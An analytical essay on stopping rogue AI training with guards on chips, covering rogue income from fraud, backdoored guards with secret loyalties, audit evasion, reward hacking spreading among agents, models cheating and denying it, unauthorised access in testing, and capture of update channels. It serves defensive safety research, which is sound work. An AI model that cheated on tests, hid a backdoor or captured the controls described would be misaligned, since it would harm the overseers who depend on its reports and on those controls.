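Trusted AI systems can take legal jobs that a rogue might otherwise have done, but they can't take illegal ones, such as running scams, selling stolen data or renting out hacked servers. The rogue may face little competition in those markets except from human criminals. This is one of the more serious objections to occupying economic niches, the kinds of work a rogue could do for money.

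The illegal markets are large enough that income from them could pay for rogue training. METR (2024) concluded that neither earning money nor obtaining chips without legal standing was a decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, although it had initially thought they might struggle with both. Its example was business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or manager to redirect a payment. With 5% of that market, AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $3 per chip-hour, $200 million would rent the chips for about nine training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

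The rogue wouldn't need a bank account either. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that the ability to acquire it is virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources. Some evaluations of self-replication already test whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

Defenders can reduce the opportunities for fraud without committing it themselves. They can use AI to verify payments, warn the targets of scams and repair vulnerable computers, all of which would be useful even if no AI went rogue. They can also concentrate on chip sales, because there are millions of possible fraud victims but far fewer sellers of thousands of well-connected accelerators, and those sellers have more to lose from a bad customer. METR's finding about chips suggests that some rogue purchases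 would still get through.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes bringing AI agents into the legal economy through "A-corps", legal entities that could own and spend assets. An agent with something to lose would gain less by going rogue, and A-corps that profited from trade would have their own reasons to thwart rogue AIs. One objection is that this would give a deceptive AI the wealth it needed to turn on people. The paper answers that such an AI would seek wealth anyway, by less visible means, and that courts could at least confiscate an A-corp's assets. This reply seems persuasive for an AI still buying chips openly, but much less so for one that has already moved its wealth beyond the courts' reach.

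### When a few chips are enough

Taking over may not require many resources. A rogue AI might persuade people to act for it, sabotage a power grid or help somebody build a biological weapon. A model that fits on one or two servers might be able to do some of this, so defenders could lose even if they held 99.99% of the chips.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that even if public institutions had a large advantage in compute, using AI to design and release a bioweapon could be much easier than using it to develop a vaccine and get it to a whole population. The defenders' extra chips could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to run trials, build factories and deliver the doses.

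A 2025 forum post on offence and defence among AIs gives a more general version, which it calls the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then success in every other domain doesn't save the defender. The post still recommends several overlapping defences, on the "Swiss cheese" principle that one layer can cover the holes in another. Under the theorem, these defences fail if any route to takeover passes through a hole in every layer in its way.

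The theorem is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show that any such domain exists. Someone would still have to argue, for example, that one engineered disease would be enough for a machine to take control, and not only to kill a great many people. Blocking rogue training also differs from guarding one domain, because a rogue that can't improve itself is weaker in every domain. It would presumably be worse at hacking, biology and deception than one that had trained a successor.

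That reply doesn't apply to a rogue that is already dangerous. DNA companies would still have to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and power grids would still need protection. Occupying new chips could at best give these defenders more time to prepare before a more capable opponent appeared.

### Rivals who see a bid for dominance

A rival government might fear the defender more than the rogue. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power will let another achieve a monopoly on very powerful AI. If the monopolist lost control of its AI, the rival's survival would be at risk, and if it kept control, the rival would be at its mercy. They therefore expect the rival to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear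 powers, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI states.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage. It moves to hidden attacks that spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. They argue that protecting a project wouldn't be practical, because building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers and insiders.

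Trusted AI holding most of the world's chips could easily look like the monopoly they describe. Suppose the United States put guards on all its own accelerators and on every one it exported. It might intend only to stop rogue training, but China would see an American system that could block training in other countries. Filling chips with paid work would look more innocent, since companies do it anyway. But an operator can switch many of those chips from serving customers to training, and a rival would have trouble telling from outside how the chips were being used.

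The same strategy also suggests how a guard might become acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep AI chips from terrorists, much as they do enriched uranium, by tracking the chips and stopping smugglers. They think rival powers share an interest in this. They also propose inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services, perhaps by AI inspectors that report little more than a verdict, and they mention joint off-switches. A guard that either side could inspect, with rules both had agreed to, would fit these proposals much better than one controlled by a single country.

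It is uncertain how well deterrence would work even between states. Generous and colleagues point out that nobody knows where governments would draw the line. They warn that if a few months' lead in AI gave one side a massive advantage, the "AI gap" could itself lead to strikes on the other's AI infrastructure. Starting to install guards could therefore be dangerous, because a rival that expected to lose its freedom to train in two years would have its best chance to act now. The standoff also would not restrain the rogue, which might not respond to threats of sanctions, prosecution or force.

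### Decisions too fast for people

If attackers and defenders both use AI, the side that waits for human approval may lose. A program can try thousands of ways into a network while an official is still reading the first alert. Defenders might feel forced to let their AI act without approval, until people could do little more than watch.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) thinks good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The remedies he considers possible are extreme, including forcibly preventing anybody from building an AGI and relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct.

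People have more time to block a training run than to stop a hacker. If a run takes 90 days, a person could spend a day reviewing a suspicious job and still decide before it was 2% complete. People have much less time if the rogue has a very large site or needs only a small fine-tuning job. Even then, they could authorise the guard beforehand to pause a job and wait, but not to pursue the intruder into other systems. The owner would lose some computing time if the alarm was false.

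A rogue AI that found a flaw in the guards could disable them in many data centres within minutes, long before people had agreed on a repair. Slow human decisions are therefore acceptable only if the chips stop running when their guard is disabled. Otherwise, the guard's developers might have to let it defend and repair itself, which would mean relying on the kind of independent AI that Byrnes describes.

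### Which plan survives

Much depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research much as people do. But he also thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that it takes only months. The discussion in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the possibility that steady progress ends in a jump to superintelligence. Developers might then find it hard to stop at an AI that could do research by itself but wasn't yet much more competent than people. Plans to build defences with such an AI depend on having time at that stage.

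The four plans need quite different things to be true.

| Plan | Takeoff speed | Coverage | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Slow enough for markets to respond | Helps in proportion to the chips and jobs taken | Trusted systems do most legal jobs at least as well as the rogue |
| Filler | Matters little once it is in place | Most spare chips | Small, because filler can't defend itself |
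| Guard | Years, unless installed beforehand | Nearly complete, or the rogue can gather few of the remaining chips | Trusted systems can see through the rogue's disguises |
| Spreading software | Slow enough for defenders to get there first | Most badly secured machines | Trusted systems are at least as good at hacking |

If takeoff lasts several years and trusted models are at least as capable as the rogue, paid work withstands most of the objections. It makes chips more expensive and takes legal income away from the rogue, it needs no new law, and it gives a rival little more to fear than the AI industry already does. It can't stop a determined rogue from completing a training run of 10^25 FLOP, because a run that size needs too few chips and too little money. Filler is justified only as an addition to a guard on spare chips.

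A guard could do much more under the same assumptions if the great powers agreed on it and the older, unguarded chips didn't give the rogue enough to train on. It would be most useful against large training runs, where much of the task is counting and people have time to decide. If takeoff took only months, a worldwide guard would need to be in place beforehand, because new protective hardware takes years to replace older chips.

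The case for a guard inside a single leading lab depends less on speed. A lab can cover every chip it owns without a treaty, starting with software. But if a rogue inside the lab were far more capable than the guard, covering every chip wouldn't be enough. The rogue could disguise its work or find flaws the lab had missed. Only simple limits, such as a cap on computing time or a switch that cuts the power, would have much chance of working.

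Spreading software is the option that needs the most to go right. The defenders must arrive before the rogue, match its skill at hacking and avoid provoking other countries, and the machines they would occupy are mostly useless for training. It might be worth trying in an emergency, on domestic machines with a court's or legislature's approval, against a rogue that wasn't much more capable than the defenders' own AI. It would not work as a way to occupy the world's accelerators in advance, even if takeoff is slow, because the owners of large data centres would remove the software.

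## How a guard on every machine could fail

A guard on every machine would prevent rogue training only while it worked, and every machine would share any weakness it had. The guard could have the wrong aims, it could be honest but faulty, or a rogue could take it over through the system that delivers its updates.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Suppose an employee of the guard's developer wants to let certain jobs through, and adds training examples that teach the guard to approve any job whose description contains a particular code of ten lower-case letters. The guard judges every other job correctly, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Guessing the trigger is impractical. There are about 141 trillion possible codes, and an auditor who tried a thousand a second would need about 4,500 years to try them all.

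Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use the term "secret loyalty" for a model that schemes to advance an attacker's interests in many different situations. Such a model doesn't need a trigger. A guard with a secret loyalty might approve the attacker's jobs slightly too readily, occasionally lose a log entry, and behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat of its kind. They think current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to do it, but may acquire both in the near future.

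Planting a backdoor already takes very little poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the same number works on the largest models, filters for training data have to be extremely accurate. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker must plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens, but that is only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. In another attack, researchers told a language model exactly how they had poisoned the data, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

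A developer could check the smaller dataset that turns a general model into a guard much more carefully than the data used to train the general model. But the guard would inherit whatever was in the general model, including anything an earlier AI had put there. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers because AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. A rogue AI inside a lab could therefore corrupt the guard before anybody installed it.

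### Whether testing can certify a guard

An auditor can test a model's behaviour from outside or examine its internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne think outside testing is unlikely to find backdoors or secret loyalties, and that internal methods often find backdoors that outside testing misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty in several models. Outside audits mostly missed it, while checks of the training data did better.

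Auditors' success also depends on how a model learned its hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it wouldn't admit to when asked. Models that learned the behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Models that were better trained not to confess were also harder to audit.

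More encouraging evidence came in November. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a detection method that worked on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts. That was sensible for checking whether the method works at all, but a guard that misbehaved only when given one secret code would be much harder to detect.

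A guard could also have bad aims even if no one tampered with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that one model scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether its extra training documents were about well-behaved or badly behaved AI.

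Training a guard on situations close to its certification test can make the test misleading. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of recent research, such training can suppress the behaviour that a test measures without reducing misalignment on separate audits. If a developer trained its guard on the certification exam, the guard might pass without being any less misaligned, so the regulator couldn't rely on the result.

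Developers seem able to fix failures they understand well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Much of a guard's job could probably be turned into well-understood problems like these, but nobody can build a benchmark for a failure until someone notices it.

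Checking a guard in use is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues say that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening.

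Current models have a mixed record in their ordinary work. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned, though he was very worried about future ones. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

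Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking, and in three of the incidents they reached the internet because of somebody else's configuration mistake. Anthropic still blamed two alignment problems as well as poor security. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is a particular concern in a guard, because its whole job is a narrow task that its developers have told it is extremely important.

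Testing can give a developer fairly good reason to trust a guard with ordinary jobs. If the guard makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary jobs, it probably errs on fewer than one in a thousand. But that result is almost no evidence of how the guard would handle a job that an attacker designed to get past it, and no test available today can certify that a guard contains no planted exception.

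### Cheating that spreads between agents

Guards that behave well alone may also behave badly together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most running the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

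When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

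Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to new work. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. That difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

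Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, and 30% were cheating without warnings. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends a good deal on the task.

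The results are also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model copying its teammates' cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the difference between the companies' models may not be stable.

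These experiments didn't involve guarding chips, but the reviewer's record of 171 correct rejections out of 172 is encouraging for the idea of an AI guard. The danger is in how guards would learn from one another. A shared record of past decisions would help every guard recognize a disguise that one of them had seen through. But if one guard wrongly approved a disguised training run, the others could follow that example. Vaid found that adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. It would probably be safer to let guards share confirmed attacks but keep their approvals out of the record.

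### The CrowdStrike outage

Software can also do great damage without bad aims. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. The update was a data file describing suspicious behaviour, and CrowdStrike released such files routinely. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

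CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small bug. The program that validated the file checked 21 input values, but the program that used the file on customers' machines received only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read memory past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had not noticed the mismatch because none of its tests required the 21st value to match anything specific.

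Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they started, so they couldn't download the correction and people had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), many systems were back within hours, and about 99% of Windows sensors were online by the evening of July 29, ten days after the update.

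CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company added a check on July 25 to stop the program from reading past the end of the list, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. CrowdStrike also began releasing this kind of file in stages and gave customers more control over when they received it. Microsoft has since worked with security companies on ways to run their products outside the kernel, so that a crash would do less harm.

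A guard could be harder to repair than the Falcon sensor because it would sit lower in the machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a guard in the management controller, which operators use to fix machines remotely. If the guard failed and disabled the controller, technicians would have to go to the servers. At eight accelerators per server, 52 million accelerators would fill 6.5 million servers. If each server took ten minutes, 10,000 technicians would need more than 13 eight-hour days, not counting travel.

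The outage was obvious, but a bug that made the guard approve every job would be harder to notice. It would cause no crashes or complaints, and customers would get slightly faster service. The bug could last for months unless somebody regularly submitted forbidden jobs to check that the guard refused them.

### Capturing the update channel

Developers must be able to update a guard, because people will find flaws in it and rogues will invent new disguises. But anyone who can get the developer's signature onto a file of their choice can replace the guard everywhere, without defeating the protections on any individual chip, such as the enclaves that researchers keep breaking.

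An attacker can do this by stealing the signing key or by altering the software before the developer signs it. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had added a backdoor to updates for Orion, a network-management program from the company SolarWinds. The updates had valid signatures, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. A rogue AI that helped to write or assemble the guard's software might be well placed to do the same.

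If the guard is an AI model, an attacker could also swap its weights for a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the saved copies of a model during its development, regularly comparing the model in use with a reference fingerprint, and requiring several people to authorise each release. These measures should catch a model swapped after signing. They can't help if the developer unknowingly signed a poisoned model, because that model would then match the reference fingerprint on every machine.

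Requiring several organisations to sign each update makes it much harder to steal enough keys to approve one. Suppose an update needs three of five keys. If a rogue has an independent 1% chance of getting each key, its chance of getting at least three is about 1 in 100,000. But the rogue needs no keys if it can hide a backdoor in an update that all the signers examine and approve. More signers also take longer to approve an urgent repair.

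A captured guard could be worse than no guard. Without guards to capture, a rogue AI would have to break into data centres separately, and could plausibly gather a tenth of a per cent of the world's chips, or about 52,000, as discussed earlier. A rogue that controlled the guards could potentially use all 52 million. It could also leave its own work out of the logs and refuse jobs from the people trying to stop it. The owners could still cut the power, but they would first have to notice a problem, and the loss of 3,200 chips from scattered places would be hard to detect.

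This matters most for the largest training runs, which ordinary obstacles would probably prevent anyway. If a rogue had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of getting enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP without a guard, and a guard had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being captured and used for such a run, installing the guard would make the run about ten times as likely. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a guard that mainly blocks small runs could easily increase the risk of very large ones.

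### Guards that fail together

An obvious precaution is to install more than one guard and let a job run only if they all approve it. Suppose there are three, and each wrongly approves 1% of rogue jobs. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve the same rogue job is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But guards may share a flaw. They might run on the same hypervisor, take updates from the same company, or have learned from the same text and so fall for the same disguise. Reliability engineers call a failure like this a common-cause failure. If p is each guard's failure rate, β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause common to all the guards, and n the number of guards, then the chance that they all fail is approximately

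P = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]^n

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the shared cause makes all three guards fail one time in a thousand. The chance that all three fail at the same time from separate causes is less than one in a million, so it hardly changes the total.

| Number of guards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
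| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a second guard helps a great deal, but further guards add almost nothing. To reduce the failure rate of three guards to two in a million, their developers would have to cut the proportion of failures that come from shared causes to about 0.01%.

The 10% is only an illustration, and the true figure for AI guards might be far higher. The formula also describes random accidents, whereas a rogue would look for the shared cause. If it found a disguise that fooled all three guards, it could use that disguise every time.

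Extra guards also cause more unnecessary stops. If each guard wrongly refuses one permitted job in a thousand, and they err on different jobs, three guards will refuse almost three in a thousand. A crash in any of them could stop the machine, as the Falcon sensor did. A two-out-of-three vote would reduce both problems, but a rogue would have to fool only two guards. If the guards fail independently, it would succeed about once in 3,400 attempts instead of once in a million.

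### Different guards on different machines

Countries that don't trust each other might prefer to use their own guards on their own machines. This limits the worst case, because capturing one guard would no longer give access to every machine. But a rogue needs only enough chips for its training run, and any one of the guards could provide them.

Suppose three guards each cover a third of the stock, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing completely. The chance that at least one fails is

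1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 3%

which is three times the chance of failure with one guard everywhere. A single failure would open about 17 million chips, enough for 54 simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP or 5,400 of 10^25. All three would fail only once in a million, so dividing the machines does protect society against losing all its computing power at once. It does so at the cost of making rogue training more likely.

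Splitting the machines into smaller groups, each with its own guard, doesn't solve this. Keeping each group below the 320,000 chips needed for a 10^27 FLOP run would require at least 163 separate guards worldwide. The chance that at least one of them would fail is about 81%, and that failure would still open enough chips for nearly 100 runs of 10^25 FLOP. Stacking different guards on each machine therefore blocks training much better than spreading them across machines.

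### How different the guards can be

Diversity in operating systems limited the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file, so they weren't affected. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar approach for AI, in which a government buys models from several developers and has them check each other's work.

It is less clear that models from different companies would fail differently. Claude's refusal to copy cheats in Vaid's experiments suggests that they sometimes would, but all five models in the British tests cheated. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors this way.

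Guards that work by different methods should share fewer causes of failure than three language models from three companies. For example, one machine could have a chip that counts operations, a separate power meter and a language model that reads the job. A backdoor in the language model wouldn't alter the meter's readings, and a cleverly worded job description wouldn't change the chip's count. This combination would be a good defence against large training runs, where all three have something to detect. In a small fine-tuning job, the chip and meter would have little to detect, so the language model would effectively be the only guard.

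### How fast to update

Releasing updates in stages takes little effort and works well against accidents like CrowdStrike's. If the company had first sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. For guards, the first stage should be much smaller than 1%. One percent of 52 million chips is 520,000, and a malicious update could open enough of those for a 10^27 training run before the second stage began. A first stage of 2,000 chips would be too small even for a 90-day run of 10^25.

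Staged releases protect much less against an attacker who is willing to wait. The backdoor in SolarWinds' software stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and one in a guard could stay inactive until the update had reached every machine. Slow releases also leave most machines exposed while they wait for an urgent repair. A developer could reasonably take weeks to release a routine improvement and hours to fix a flaw that a rogue was already using, but a rogue might then try to create an emergency to get its own update through quickly.

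Operators also need a way to return to the previous version if an update goes wrong. But that version may have the flaw the update was meant to fix, and security engineers work hard to stop attackers from reinstalling old software. One compromise is to keep a simple emergency guard on each machine that blocks all large training jobs until somebody installs a good version.

### When the guard stops working

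Designers must decide what the chips do if their guard crashes. If the chips keep running ("fail open"), a rogue can crash the guard and then start training. If they stop ("fail closed"), a bug like CrowdStrike's could shut down every guarded chip in the world. At $2 an hour each, stopping 52 million of them would waste about $2.5 billion of computing time a day, and the harm to hospitals and other users could be much greater. A rogue that couldn't train on the chips might still cause such a shutdown as an attack, or threaten to.

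Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. For accidents, he proposes circuit-breakers that act automatically and are quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting control, he recommends escalating step by step and removing the threat before relaxing any controls, because the AI may have left dormant copies behind. A guard could crash because of an accident or an attack. An operator who mistook an attack for a bug and quickly reset the guard might hand the machine back to the rogue AI that had caused the crash.

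Chips serving an approved model could keep running while the guard was down, since a sudden stop would do the most harm there. New jobs and large training runs could wait until people understood the cause. Expiring licences would allow a similar grace period. If every licence lasted a week, a rogue that disabled the guards would need more than 41,000 chips to complete 10^25 FLOP before the licences ran out, compared with 3,200 over 90 days. These measures wouldn't help against a captured guard, which would seem to be working normally and could keep approving whatever the rogue wanted.

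### Guards with narrow powers

The best protection against capture is to limit what the guard can do. A rogue AI that took over a guard in the hypervisor would control the whole machine. If the guard were instead a separate chip that could only grant or withhold permission, the rogue could approve its own jobs but would still need another way to get them onto the machine. Capture would then leave the world roughly where it would have been without a guard, except that the rogue could also block other people's legitimate work.

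A narrow guard is also easier to check. People can read every line of a small program that counts operations, or prove mathematically that it follows its specification, which nobody can do for a language model. Such a program has no aims that could be misaligned, and if no one can change it after manufacture, no one can take it over through an update. But any bug would then be permanent, and the program can't detect rogue training disguised in a way its designers didn't think of.

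A language model could still advise. It would read jobs in isolation and could at most hold a doubtful one for a person to review. It could not control other machines or change its own software. Banerjee and Aarne favour restrictions like these, which they call "AI control", for any model that might be compromised. If the adviser had a backdoor, a rogue could get small fine-tuning jobs past it. The counter would still block a run of 10^25 FLOP, provided it could recognise the parts of a divided run.

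## Who would control the guard, and whether control could be taken back

Even if nobody can reprogram the counter, somebody has to choose its limit, sign the licences and decide who is exempt. A guard that never crashed, couldn't be fooled by a rogue and did exactly what its controller wanted would give that controller a say over every large training run in the world. Everybody else would need a way to end that control if the controller abused it or refused to give it up.

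### How an emergency power becomes permanent

Suppose a rogue AI has done serious damage, and a legislature gives a government agency control of the guards for two years. The agency may block only unauthorised training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Nobody at the agency is corrupt or wants to run the country.

The definition of "rogue" widens early on. Some smaller training runs turn out to be dangerous, so the agency lowers the size limit. It then adds any model that could help people get round the guard, which is sensible but also covers most research into how guards fail. Each change deals with a real problem, and the agency drafts the new definition because it has the evidence.

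To apply the wider definition, the agency has to inspect more computing jobs, and so it learns what every lab is training, by what methods and with what success. That knowledge is very valuable if the agency also runs AI projects or has a favourite contractor.

Chips are scarce, so the agency's delays start to determine which labs get ahead, and it can do a lab a lot of harm without ever refusing it anything. The largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, so if the agency holds a lab's job for 90 days of review, the lab's competitors will by then be training with about 1.5 times as much compute as when it applied.

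After two years, the legislature considers taking the power back. Most of its evidence about whether the danger has passed comes from the agency, and the legislature's own staff do their research with AI models that run on guarded chips. Replacing the guard would require training a new one, which may take a run large enough to need the agency's licence. The legislature could set aside some unguarded chips for this, but the 3,200 needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP would also be enough for a rogue training run of the same size.

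In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argued that governments could use chips to govern AI because chips are easy to detect, count and withhold. They also warned that the same control could invade privacy and concentrate power. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls regularly as the technology changed. The recommendation on small-scale computing is hard to follow because it would exempt the fine-tuning jobs that fit on eight chips.

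### Coups and lock-in

Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy, and enough people to keep working. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power by doing those jobs itself. They are mainly concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from their research organisation, Forethought, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

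Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for a coup. Leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone. AI systems could have secret loyalties, like those an insider might plant in a guard. A few people could also get exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires.

A guard most directly affects who has access to powerful AI, since its purpose is to keep other people from training powerful models. If its controller is exempt, the controller will eventually have abilities that nobody else is allowed to develop. If the guard takes orders from a single office, its loyalty to one leader is also a danger. An official ordered to block the opposition's computing might refuse, resign or tell a newspaper, but a guard that always obeyed its controller would block it.

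A guard that only counted operations couldn't stage a coup by itself, but it could help its controller keep power afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution with AGI could keep the same goals indefinitely by preserving a detailed record of them without error, using AGI to carry them out faithfully, and preventing anyone from disrupting it. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

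Finnveden and colleagues list several things that have brought down institutions in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. A worldwide guard would weaken at least two of these threats, because it would stop foreign rivals from training an AI to challenge the institution and inventors from upsetting it with a better one. Ageing would still affect the people who command the guard, but not the software itself.

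Lock-in on that scale is speculative. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's definition, which requires a "singleton", a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level, run by an AGI whose values never change. An agency that licenses training runs would have far less power than that. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and admitted that his main treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Even if no institution could last a trillion years, a controller who kept the power for 50 years could do enough damage to justify worrying about a guard.

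Concentrated control could also bring back the danger the guard was meant to prevent. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The person would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

### If nobody guards the chips

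Leaving chips unguarded may not prevent domination either, since one lab could get so far ahead that the others never catch up. Davidson and colleagues discuss concentration of power between AI projects as well as within them, and either kind could happen without a guard. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its leaders could have used them to train five models of 10^27 FLOP at once, and no outside guard would have checked whom those models obeyed.

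A guard could prevent a coup. If a lab's chief executive secretly ordered the training of a model loyal only to him, an independent guard might notice the large, undeclared run. This is a substantial benefit, but only if the guard's rules also bind the people who control it. If the lab controlled its own guard, the chief executive could order it to ignore the run.

So the reply is a good reason not to assume that unguarded chips are safe, but it only weakly supports giving one party control of the guard. Without a guard, power over compute starts out divided among at least five large owners and several governments, who can watch and compete with one another. A worldwide guard under one controller would end that division immediately.

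### Company, police, army or sovereign

The kinds of organisation people already use to protect things differ mainly in who gives the orders and how others can remove them.

| Form | Who gives it orders | What usually limits it | How people can end its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security company | The owner who hires it | Contract, liability and competition | The owner cancels the contract |
| Police force | A government, under public law | Grounds for suspicion, warrants and open trials | The legislature changes the law |
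| Army | The head of state or government | Laws that keep it out of domestic affairs | Civilians cut its budget or replace its commanders |
| Security service | A few ministers or officials | Oversight in secret | The legislature abolishes it, if it knows enough to want to |
| Sovereign | Nobody | Its own restraint | Revolution or conquest |

A security company is well suited to providing a guard that a lab installs against its own rogue agents, because the lab wants the protection and can compare suppliers and switch between them. But the company can't restrain the customer who pays it, so it is no use against an owner who wants to train in secret.

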